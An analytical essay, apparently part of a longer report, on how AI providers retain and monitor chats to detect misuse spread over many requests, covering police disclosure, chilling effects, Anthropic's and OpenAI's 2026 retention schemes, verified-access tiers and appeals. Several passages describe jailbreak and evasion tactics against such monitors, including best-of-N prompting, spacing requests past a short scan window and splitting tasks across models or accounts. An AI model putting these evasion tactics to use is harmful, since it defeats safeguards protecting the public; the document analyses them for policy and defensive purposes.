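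The argument for disclosure is strong in this case. Employees had already read the conversations, so the user had lost most of her privacy within the company, and some employees were worried enough to consider calling the police. The police knew things that OpenAI didn't, since they had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. Aggregation can also protect people, since combining the two sets of facts might have changed how seriously somebody took them.

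The argument against a lower threshold is that novelists, players of violent games and unhappy teenagers also describe shootings. OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts have looked as alarming as this one without an attack following. If there were 999 for every one that preceded an attack, a rule that reported them all would send police to 999 other homes to reach one attacker. Someone who weighs a visit against eight deaths might accept that, especially if the officers were trained for such visits. But the visits could go badly, as they did for Rizwaan Sabir, and people with violent thoughts might stop mentioning them to any service that could report what they said.

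OpenAI has since moved towards disclosing more to police. Its vice-president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, promised stronger procedures for contacting police and a direct point of contact with Canadian law enforcement. She also wrote, as quoted in *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*, that OpenAI would report the same account if it discovered it today. Conversations that fell below the reporting threshold in 2025 would thus go to the police under the later one. A provider that keeps old records can apply new rules to what people wrote under the old ones.

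The case gives only limited support to history monitors. The conversations described violence openly, so software found them without inferring a hidden purpose from individually harmless messages. OpenAI's failure, if it was one, came after the flag. The company was also able to give the police information eight months later, which is a reason to keep some records of flagged accounts, but not of all accounts.

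The case for linking accounts is stronger. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that Van Rootselaar opened another account after the ban, and that OpenAI found it only after the police had released her name. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, also notes that she kept using ChatGPT after the ban. A provider that could recognise a banned person would have had another chance to notice her. But to recognise banned people reliably, it would need identifying information from every new customer, including those who had never broken a rule.

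### Whether people stop asking

People can also lose something before a provider holds any record, if they decide not to ask a question. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when the threat of surveillance or punishment deters people from doing something lawful. The effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the questions people didn't ask.

The best-known attempt uses Wikipedia. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, which revealed the National Security Agency's large-scale internet surveillance. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, asked whether people then read fewer Wikipedia articles that they might not want the government to see them reading.

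He counted monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 English-language articles matching terrorism-related keywords on a government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it. A sudden drop at the event or a change in the slope suggests that the event had an effect.

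Average monthly views fell 19% after the revelations, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. That comparison doesn't account for trends, so Penney also fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after. He left out the article on Hamas, whose readership had risen sharply during two wars in Gaza. Views of the other 47 articles dropped immediately by roughly 24%. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month.

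Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped, by about 15%, so most of the immediate fall may have had nothing to do with terrorism or surveillance. Subtracting the general drop leaves a fall of about ten percentage points. Penney compares this with a study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who found that Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the same revelations.

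Penney then narrowed the set to 30 articles that survey participants had rated as more sensitive, and compared them with articles about domestic security agencies, which he expected to worry readers less. The sensitive articles lost 26% of their views. The comparison group lost 19% after he removed two outliers, a loss he marks as statistically significant in his table but calls insignificant in his text. When he also corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the comparison group's loss fell to 7% and was not significant, while the sensitive articles still lost 25%. Views of a separate group of articles about infrastructure did not drop significantly.

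The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the comparison and the correction. The change in slope is harder to dismiss, because readership of the sensitive articles began to fall while the comparison groups showed no significant change in trend. Other events could still have contributed. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, which would make the later fall look larger.

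Penney acknowledges that he had no true control group, because the surveillance could have affected everybody. He counted page views rather than people, and he couldn't tell which countries the views came from or whether readers had found the same information elsewhere. His data end in August 2014, so they can't show whether the effect lasted. When he asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid such topics if the government were monitoring them, the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. This suggests some reluctance, but not a general fear of looking things up.

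The study is decent evidence that publicity about surveillance deterred some lawful reading, but it can't be used to estimate the effect on chatbot users. Snowden revealed secret monitoring by a government, whereas AI companies disclose theirs in terms of service that few people read. Companies also can't arrest anyone, although the Tumbler Ridge dispute has made them more likely to report users to the police. A chatbot user reveals much more than a Wikipedia reader because she explains why she wants to know. She may therefore have more reason to hold back, but she may also more easily forget that anyone could be watching.

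No comparable before-and-after study of chatbot users seems to exist. Data from WildChat and ChatGPT's memories show that many people still confide in chatbots, and WildChat's users did so after agreeing to share their conversations. The data can't show how many people kept quiet, because questions they never asked aren't in either dataset.

Providers could measure better than outsiders whether users avoid sensitive subjects once they know their chats may be read. In February 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI employees read flagged chats and debate whether to call the police. OpenAI could compare how often people asked about depression, violent thoughts or poisons before and after that month, and see whether questions about innocuous topics changed in the same way. It would need only monthly totals by subject, with no names or stored conversations.

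## The 2026 dispute over compulsory retention for Anthropic's strongest models

People with personal Claude accounts must accept Anthropic's retention terms, but large companies can negotiate. Many had secured *zero data retention*, an agreement that a provider will not store a customer's prompts and outputs in normal operation. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that option for its strongest models, saying it needed a record to detect attacks spread over many requests. After companies objected, Anthropic built a system that lets them hold the record themselves.

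### The rule of 9 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and only approved organisations could use it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets out a new rule that took effect the same day and required every prompt and output to be retained for 30 days on every platform that offered the models.

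The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. A company that bought directly from Anthropic could turn on retention in one workspace and keep zero retention in its others, but staff could use only Anthropic's less capable models in the workspaces without retention.

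Anthropic gave three examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. One was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. The other two were state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, both of which Anthropic had described in reports the year before.

These examples don't all support a 30-day record. Hundreds of near-identical prompts would probably arrive close together, so a much shorter record might reveal them. The espionage campaign is a better argument for a long record, but Anthropic detected it almost nine months before the rule existed, using records it already had. The attackers' accounts presumably didn't have zero data retention, so the campaign doesn't show that attackers were using the accounts the new rule covers.

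Anthropic later gave a reason that does concern those accounts. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, mentions cases in which someone stole or misused business customers' login credentials. A thief who uses a bank's login is covered by the bank's privacy terms, and each request may look like ordinary work by a bank employee. A change in the account's behaviour over time might be the only sign of the theft.

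### Limits on reading and keeping the data

Under the June text, Anthropic's employees could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations, using software that prevented them from copying or downloading anything. A log they couldn't alter recorded each access. After 30 days Anthropic deleted the data automatically, unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

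Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) adds that Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data or use it for anything except safety. A technical white paper from Anthropic described the protections and the cases in which the company would keep data for longer. According to Forrester, Anthropic also wanted the data to reduce false positives. This is a legitimate benefit of human review of flagged conversations, because a reviewer who sees the penetration tester's repair advice from Friday can tell that Wednesday's flag was a mistake, and Anthropic can then adjust its software.

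The exception for longer retention soon broadened. The June text required a safety investigation for data to be exempt from deletion, but by July Anthropic was exempting any data that its automated systems had flagged. In October, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also gave "potential harm", without the word "serious", as an example of a reason for human review.

This may only have clarified what Anthropic was already doing. Soon after the launch, TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reported that the company could keep flagged content for up to two years if needed for investigation or enforcement. The wording still matters because, if a flag alone is enough for longer retention, Anthropic could keep a mistakenly flagged conversation about 24 times as long as an unflagged one. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which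 gives the terms as of 24 November, again mentions only safety investigations and legal duties, so the company's own pages are inconsistent about whether a flag is enough.

### Why businesses objected

Microsoft reportedly responded at once by restricting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its legal and compliance teams reviewed the rule, because staff might enter customers' information or company secrets. TechRadar reports that Microsoft told employees to use its own alternatives, so the restriction probably disrupted Microsoft less than it would have disrupted a company with no AI products. Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*, and later restored them. The rule therefore applied to actual use for less of the summer than its dates suggest.

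Regulated companies had more specific objections. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify all its customers, change its contracts and check that the supplier meets its internal rules. Rules also limit who may read some information, such as privileged legal advice and drug-safety reports. If Anthropic's software flagged a law firm's conversation, an Anthropic reviewer might read what a client had told a lawyer in confidence, which would not be permissible even if the reviewer had good intentions.

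This account of the objections comes mainly from Anthropic, which also says that the companies "generally understood" the value of retention. The GDPR covers personal data and allows companies to store it for a limited time if they have a legal basis, so Willing (2026) overstates the law in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* by writing that storing proprietary data violates it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more plausibly calls retention by a provider awkward to approve under the GDPR.

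Forrester pointed out that the rule overrode agreements companies had already negotiated, and that they could not opt out if they wanted to use the new models. Refusing the models might not prevent retention either, because any of a company's software suppliers could start using Fable 5 overnight. A bank could ban the model and still have its data kept for 30 days through the firm that runs its customer-service software.

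Forrester also noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House executive order on voluntarily sharing new models with the government before release, and suggested that safety monitoring and government access were now closer together. This is a weak reason for concern, because the executive order covered models, not customers' conversations. The ordinary risk that a court or government agency demands stored data is more serious, as the court order to preserve ChatGPT's logs showed.

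In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and said it could do real harm to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Anthropic still called retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

### OpenAI's offer to monitor without reading

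A week later, OpenAI declined to follow Anthropic. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, it promised that eligible business customers could keep zero data retention with its most advanced models. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and said that its existing checks for these customers assessed each interaction separately.

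Its answer was a history monitor called Private Safety Processing, which works as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
3. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity.
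4. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to act against the account. Its staff can't read the conversations, even after a flag.
5. The customer can investigate in its own systems, and can choose to send OpenAI material to support an appeal.

Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception. US law requires OpenAI to report such material, so it keeps flagged images for staff to review.

The phrase "zero data retention" is slightly misleading here, because the text still exists somewhere. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider only the alert.

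OpenAI's example shows how easily such a monitor could flag an innocent professional. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, told reporters about a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Such signals could reveal an attack, she said, according to Axios. They could equally come from a penetration tester working on a contract. OpenAI would know only that its software had found, for example, serious cybersecurity activity, and would have to decide whether to restrict the tester's firm without seeing the evidence. The firm could send OpenAI the conversations to clear her, but only if its client allowed that.

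The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details, including on false positives. The Next Web pointed out that outsiders could not verify that the system operated without anyone at OpenAI reading the content until OpenAI published a technical paper, which it had promised for September. The *Wall Street Journal* interpreted the announcement as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, and Microsoft was reportedly among the first companies to test the system.

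### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic said it had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important to the global economy. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) describes these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers, so their approval is weak evidence of what smaller companies wanted.

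An early version opened to eligible customers on 23 November. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that customers must still keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, but can do so in their own cloud storage, under encryption keys they hold. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that any temporary copies the provider holds are deleted once the data reaches that storage.

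Automated checks then scan the stored conversations for stolen credentials, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and AI agents that exceed what their users intended. For customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or a version that Google manages, the cloud company runs these checks within its own systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations, and that neither company uses them for training.

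When the checks find something suspicious, they create a "Safety Case", a short record that contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the reference numbers of the flagged conversations, but none of their text. The customer's security staff look up the conversations, decide whether the suspicion is justified and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives an alert and some data about the monitoring, but not the text of the conversations.

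It is less clear how much history the checks examine at once. Anthropic refers to a "rolling window" without giving its length, and Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for these models, told Metz that there would be occasional 15-minute scans. That could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of activity. If it covers only 15 minutes, an attacker could avoid detection by waiting between requests, and there would be little reason to keep data for 30 days. Help Net Security also noted that Anthropic had argued for storing data for a meaningful time but had never explained why 30 days was the right length.

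Another gap is attacks spread across several companies. Suppose a thief uses logins stolen from three banks and sends a third of the requests through each. Each bank's storage holds only its own part. Anthropic says effective detection must connect activity across accounts, but it didn't explain in its September announcement whether the checks can compare data held by separate customers. Anthropic might still notice three similar alerts if each part looked suspicious enough to trigger one.

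### When the employer reviews the flag

Moving review to the customer should make some false positives easier to resolve. If the hospital's security team receives a Safety Case about the toxicologist, it can look up her job in the staff directory, while an Anthropic reviewer would have to rely on what she says about it. Anthropic acknowledges that human review helps clear false positives.

But someone has to investigate the flags. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent users each month, as in the earlier invented examples, a bank with 50,000 users would receive about 50 mistaken flags a month and, in most months, probably no correct ones. Large banks already have staff who handle security alerts, but a small firm might ignore the flags, or restrict any flagged employee because that takes less time than investigating.

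The arrangement also protects the company's secrets better than its employees' privacy. Suppose the woman whose father had pesticide poisoning had asked her questions from her work account. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer she would never meet might have read them, whereas under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a colleague in the security department might read them and learn about her father's illness and the loan on the farm. She might well prefer that a stranger read them. Many employers could already read chats in work accounts, but a Safety Case gives them a reason to open this one.

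Anthropic also loses the ability to read flagged conversations to find out why its software made a mistake, and it has promised not to train its classifiers on them. It has to rely on customers' reports to learn how often the monitor is wrong. Customers who clear an employee may have little reason to write a careful explanation. A customer that is itself misusing Claude would hold the evidence and review its own case, though Anthropic's alert and its checks on each request provide some protection against that.

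### Whether the retained records caught attacks

Neither company has supported its central claim with figures. In September Anthropic wrote that it had seen "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse in recent months. It didn't say how much came from customers who had previously had zero data retention, or name an attack that the 30-day record had revealed and other safeguards had missed. OpenAI gave a hypothetical example but no real cases. Neither company said how many legitimate customers its cross-request monitoring had flagged.

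Anthropic's September threat report, as summarised by Help Net Security, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This is further evidence that real attacks extend over several sessions, but it doesn't establish that a 30-day record exposed this one, or that a monitor with a day of history would have missed it.

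OpenAI's position may be the best support for some kind of history monitoring. OpenAI was competing for customers who disliked retention, so it would have benefited from claiming that checks on single requests were enough. Instead, it said they were not enough and built a system to connect requests. OpenAI's view is still a judgement rather than a measurement, and it doesn't support Anthropic's original demand that the text be kept outside the customer's control.

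Anthropic's own exemption weakens that demand further. From 1 September it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. The exemption was still available in late November and also covered Fable 5.2, which was added to the list on 9 November. It applies to customers' internal business applications, though some products built on Claude can pass it on to their own business users. It does not cover Mythos models, and Anthropic can withdraw it at any time, including in response to misuse.

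Anthropic called retention essential, then a few weeks later went without it for some customers for at least twelve weeks. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because the customers are companies that Anthropic can identify, few of them are likely to be attackers, and the checks on individual requests continue. But stolen business credentials were one of Anthropic's main reasons for the rule, and those checks are poorly suited to detecting them. Anthropic most likely considered the extra risk from these customers small enough to accept for a few months to keep their business.

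### Better terms for businesses than for consumers

By late November, Anthropic held different amounts of a person's history depending mainly on what kind of customer they were. The table shows the main arrangements for its strongest generally available models.

| Customer | Who keeps the text | For how long | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Anthropic | No fixed period; the user can delete it | Anthropic |
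| Business on the default terms | Anthropic, or the cloud company for customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | At least 30 days | Approved reviewers at Anthropic |
| Business with the temporary exemption | Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company | Not kept after processing | Nobody at Anthropic |
| Business with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer | 30 days | The customer's own staff |

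Within twelve weeks of the June rule, businesses had got Anthropic to announce a new system and grant an exemption until it was ready. Their objections mattered because they provide most of Anthropic's revenue, according to a CNBC report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. They could also switch to OpenAI once it had made its offer. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* describes the sequence as the one Anthropic had feared, in which a competitor offered zero retention and Anthropic changed its policy less than a month later.

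Consumers gained nothing from either company. PYMNTS reports that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, and OpenAI's new system doesn't cover personal ChatGPT plans. Consumers had less reason to protest in June because Anthropic already kept their chats. They also have no purchasing department to bargain for them, and a single cancelled subscription barely affects a provider's revenue.

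Bargaining power is one possible reason for the difference, but there are others. An attacker can open a consumer account more easily than it can pass for a systemically important bank, so a provider has better grounds for watching consumers. Most people also don't rent cloud storage or employ a security team, both of which Enterprise Frontier Safeguards requires. These reasons explain why consumers couldn't have the same system, but not why consumer chats have no 30-day limit. A penetration tester at a large bank can have her chats deleted automatically after 30 days, while a freelancer who does the same work on a personal plan has to delete hers herself.

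## Less intrusive ways to detect split-up misuse

A freelancer can't negotiate with a provider the way a bank can, so how much monitoring harms her depends on how the provider designs it for everyone. The provider could collect less about her, let her prove she is a legitimate user, or respond to a flag with something milder than a ban.

A hypothetical security researcher works alone. She buys home routers, looks for flaws in their software and reports them to the manufacturers, some of which pay for reports. Small businesses occasionally hire her to test their networks. To study one router, she asks a chatbot about thirty questions over a month, such as how the router stores passwords and how to confirm that a flaw is real. Most of the answers could also help an attacker break into the same routers.

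### Monitoring fewer subjects or fewer models

A provider could keep histories only of requests about dangerous subjects. A classifier would check each request and add it to the user's history if it concerned, say, breaking into computers or growing viruses. The provider would delete everything else after answering. If 2% of a million users ever asked about these subjects, the provider would keep 20,000 histories instead of a million, and a monitor that checks histories for misuse couldn't wrongly flag the other 980,000 users.

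The router researcher would be one of the 20,000. Her history would contain her questions about routers but not those about her tax return, which keeps the rest of her life private. But like the 2025 benchmark's buffer of suspicious prompts, her history would leave out much of the evidence that she has an ordinary job, which makes a false positive more likely.

The provider would not record any part of an attack whose subject wasn't on the list. It probably would not have recorded Livelsberger's question about whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A longer list would capture more of these parts but also create histories for more people.

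Anthropic already limits its 30-day retention rule to a list of models, which as of 9 November 2026 had six entries, all versions of Fable or Mythos. A list of models is easier to administer than a list of subjects, but it is a crude measure of danger. If a company plans an office party with Fable 5.2, the record is kept for 30 days by default. The list leaves out Opus 5.5, which an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* called the company's most capable cyber model yet. An attacker could also send the easy pieces of a task to an unlisted model and only the hardest to a listed one.

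OpenAI's terms for developers include a narrower option called Safety Retention. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer on particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, and may then keep the content its classifiers flag and let its staff read it. Customers who have given no cause for concern are unaffected, but OpenAI needs another way to identify suspicious customers first, and the notice warns those who are misusing the models.

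### Keeping a score instead of the text

A provider could also delete every prompt and keep only a risk score that fades with time. Each request adds points, and the total halves after a set period, the half-life *h*. If *t* is the time since the previous request, the rule is:

new score = old score × 2^(−*t*/*h*) + points for the current request

The rule is hardest on people who work steadily. Suppose the half-life is seven days and the monitor flags anyone who reaches 10 points. The researcher, who asks one two-point question a day, reaches the threshold on the seventh day, while an attacker who asks one a week never quite reaches 4 points. With a half-life of 28 days, the monitor would flag the attacker in the tenth week, but it would flag the researcher on the sixth day, and her score would climb towards 82.

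A single number also can't distinguish thirty mildly suspicious questions about unrelated things from thirty that are parts of one plan. The provider could instead store which components of an attack the answers had supplied, as Isak and Dressman's inventory does, and let each entry expire. This record would be better evidence of split-up misuse but would reveal more about the user.

Storing a score instead of the text leaves much less for a thief or a court to obtain, but a mistaken score is harder to correct. By default, OpenAI's logs for developers keep prompts, responses and classifier outputs for up to 30 days. Customers whom OpenAI approves can use a setting called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps nearly all customer content out of those logs.

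### Looking at groups of conversations

Patterns across many users can reveal some misuse, even if nobody reads an individual's chats. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in December 2024, is an early system for this kind of analysis. Claude summarises each conversation in a sample and is instructed to leave out identifying details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that are too small and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might see that many people asked for help with web applications without seeing who they were.

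Anthropic reported that Clio helped it find a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and the company removed the network. This is decent evidence that grouped analysis can detect misuse made up of acceptable requests. But spam is repetitive, so its pieces resemble one another much more than the pieces of a split-up attack do.

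The system also helped Anthropic find false positives. Anthropic's classifiers had sometimes flagged programming questions about security and networking as hacking attempts, and had also flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. Correcting such mistakes would help the router researcher without anyone looking at her account.

Clio reduces how much staff need to read, but it may not reduce how much the provider keeps, because the software needs conversations to summarise. To remove a network, the provider must also trace the group back to accounts, and the analysis is then no longer anonymous.

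The minimum group size protects individuals, but it also hides an attacker who works alone. If he asks ten questions on ten subjects, each may fall into a different group, among hundreds of legitimate questions. Smaller groups would make him easier to find, but would also make it easier to recognise the few people who study a particular router.

### Proving eligibility without giving a name

Collecting less gives the provider no new evidence that the researcher is legitimate. A privacy-preserving credential could supply some. It builds on work from the 1980s by the cryptographer David Chaum, who showed how an organisation could sign a digital token without being able to recognise it later. A version for chatbots might work like this:

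1. A professional body checks the researcher's qualifications once and puts a signed credential on her phone.
2. When she opens an account, the phone sends the provider a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential. The proof doesn't show which one, so the provider can't find out her name even with the professional body's help.
3. The phone also calculates a code from a secret number in the credential and the provider's name. She always gets the same code at that provider, so it can recognise a second account. She gets a different code at every other provider, so companies can't use the codes to combine their records.

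*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar credential that would show only that the holder is a real person. Each issuer would give a person just one.

Limiting accounts addresses a weakness that no analysis of requests can remove. The remedies Sun and colleagues list include linking accounts reliably and making each new identity harder to obtain, and a credential could do both. It would also have let OpenAI recognise the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account without knowing her name, but only if every user had needed a credential.

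A lasting pseudonym could reduce false positives for the researcher because the monitor could recognise her as a familiar user. But it would link all her questions to one code, and those questions might still reveal her name. She could no longer use a separate account for each project. A mistaken ban would also do more harm, since the provider would recognise her code and refuse her a new account.

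The provider would no longer be able to identify a dangerous user to the police. A credential also wouldn't stop someone who had stolen or rented one, or a qualified professional who meant harm. People without suitable documents could lose access altogether.

### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both run schemes that give individuals wider permissions once they have proved their identity and described their security work. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, grew out of its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot. The table shows the main tiers, based on OpenAI's terms as of 30 November 2026 and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of 2 December.

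| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of the work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Assessing known flaws, analysing malware, responding to break-ins |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Assessing and confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to break-ins |
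| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

To get Daybreak Blue, the router researcher must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key to log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes a government ID. Completing every step doesn't guarantee approval. The key makes it harder for a thief to use her account and get her flagged, and it doesn't record anything she asks. But if she loses all her keys and recovery codes, she may lose the account for good.

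Anthropic also requires a paid plan and a description of her security work. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original government photo ID, not a student card or employee badge, and sometimes a live selfie. A company called Persona holds the images, which Anthropic can view when it needs to, such as during an appeal.

Approval would help with only part of the researcher's work. Anthropic's Defense Access covers her independent bug-bounty research, but developing an exploit falls under Red Team Access. Her paid tests for small businesses also need a separate approval. As a sole trader, she could apply for Red Team Access as a testing firm if her business had a suitable accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Without either, she would not qualify because she works alone and Anthropic wants at least two testers with professional certifications.

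Daybreak Blue leaves the standard safeguards in place on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. She would get fewer refusals on older models, but only when testing systems she owns or has permission to test. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Daybreak Red, though it says some individuals have access as an exception.

The researcher would also still be monitored. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its programme, except organisations with an exemption for their Fable or Mythos models. By default, it also requires human review of automated flags. Daybreak doesn't change a customer's retention settings or include zero data retention. If the researcher had avoided giving her name before, verification would link it to her security work.

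Verification makes some lies harder. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms, and a formal application would have required documents. But proof of employment doesn't show what someone intends to do, and approved staff can still misuse their access or lose their credentials. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

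Neither company publishes a false-positive rate for approved users, so it is harder to say how many false positives verification prevents. Both companies warn that these users may still have legitimate work blocked.

Access restrictions may prevent misuse, but they exclude some defenders because of where they work or whom they serve. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police. The October version of its programme page also says that Anthropic considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access.

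In biology, access depends even more on belonging to an institution. OpenAI has a tier for vetted organisations that describe themselves and their intended research. A separate programme gives select institutions more detailed answers after OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors these users for abuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, eligible business customers can request its specialised biology model, and academic laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate plan. The vaccine researcher might qualify through a laboratory in Boston, while a colleague at a European university would need her university to have a business agreement.

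No tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program changes the company's biology safeguards. None of these programmes helps the journalist who studies extremist groups, since they cover only cybersecurity and biology.

### Responses milder than a ban

A provider can also reduce the harm from false positives by reacting less severely to weak evidence. The hypothetical monitor from earlier wrongly flagged about 1,000 people in a million. If each of them lost ten minutes to a milder response, they would lose about a week in total, compared with about 30 years if each lost an account for eleven days, as log4j did.

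The provider could first ask the researcher for context. Attackers can invent a story, so a question with a checkable answer is more useful than an open request to explain. For example, she could link to the manufacturer's public invitation to test its routers, which would show that such research is allowed without revealing what she had found. A paid test for a client is harder to verify, because naming the client might break her contract.

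Another option is to have a weaker model answer flagged requests. When safety classifiers flag a request to Anthropic's Fable 5, a less capable Claude model can answer it instead. This fallback doesn't necessarily depend on a user's history. For example, Anthropic doesn't keep the text of customers with the temporary exemption from retention, but it still runs real-time classifiers on their requests. A history monitor could trigger the same kind of fallback, but the fallback's existence isn't evidence that one does.

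Falling back to a weaker model would let the researcher keep working. That model might explain password storage well but miss an unusual flaw, so the provider should tell her about the switch. Attackers would also still get some help. Because a fallback seems mild, a provider might accept many more false positives than it would if every flag led to a ban.

Delaying answers helps when an attack depends on speed. OpenAI's safety systems can slow a cybersecurity request as well as block or reroute it. Holding an answer for an hour would greatly hinder an automated intrusion that sends several requests a second, but it would barely affect an attacker who asks one question a week. The researcher could probably wait an hour, but Hugging Face's staff probably couldn't have.

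Human review makes more sense once the evidence is strong enough to justify reading someone's chats. A reviewer could start with the flagged exchange and open more only if that exchange was unclear. This would expose less of the researcher's life than reading her whole history, though the reviewer might miss the report to the manufacturer that would clear her.

Providers can then keep suspension for cases of strong evidence or immediate danger. It should come with details the user can respond to, such as the date, the activity and the rule the provider thinks she broke, rather than only a two-word label like the one log4j received.

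Withholding explanations from suspended users leaves attackers with their main source of feedback, which is seeing which requests the monitor allows or blocks. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, an attacker that learned from this feedback succeeded 99.4% of the time without any written reasons, compared with 47.2% for one that stuck to a fixed approach. That is good evidence that feedback helps attackers. Providers can reasonably worry that explanations would also help attackers avoid detection, but they can name the activity that led to a suspension without disclosing their thresholds.

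### What an appeal needs

Appeals work better when the provider reviews the disputed decision instead of asking the user to prove her good character. In September, Anthropic (2026) described a form that approved cybersecurity users can submit when they suspect a false positive. Staff review the block and use the feedback to improve the safeguards. OpenAI asks blocked users for the exact message, the time and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. It tells them not to send secrets or clients' confidential data unless it specifically asks for them. Both procedures could help the researcher without requiring her whole history.

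A refusal from a verification programme can be harder to appeal. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says that OpenAI turned them down even though they had passed the identity check, and that Anthropic had approved them at once. OpenAI's support staff replied that they couldn't override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. This is one person's account. By November, OpenAI allowed another attempt when its verification page offered one, but its support staff still couldn't overturn or explain a refusal.

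OpenAI has also removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. A fairer remedy would restore access unless the new check found a real problem, since these users had done nothing to lose it.

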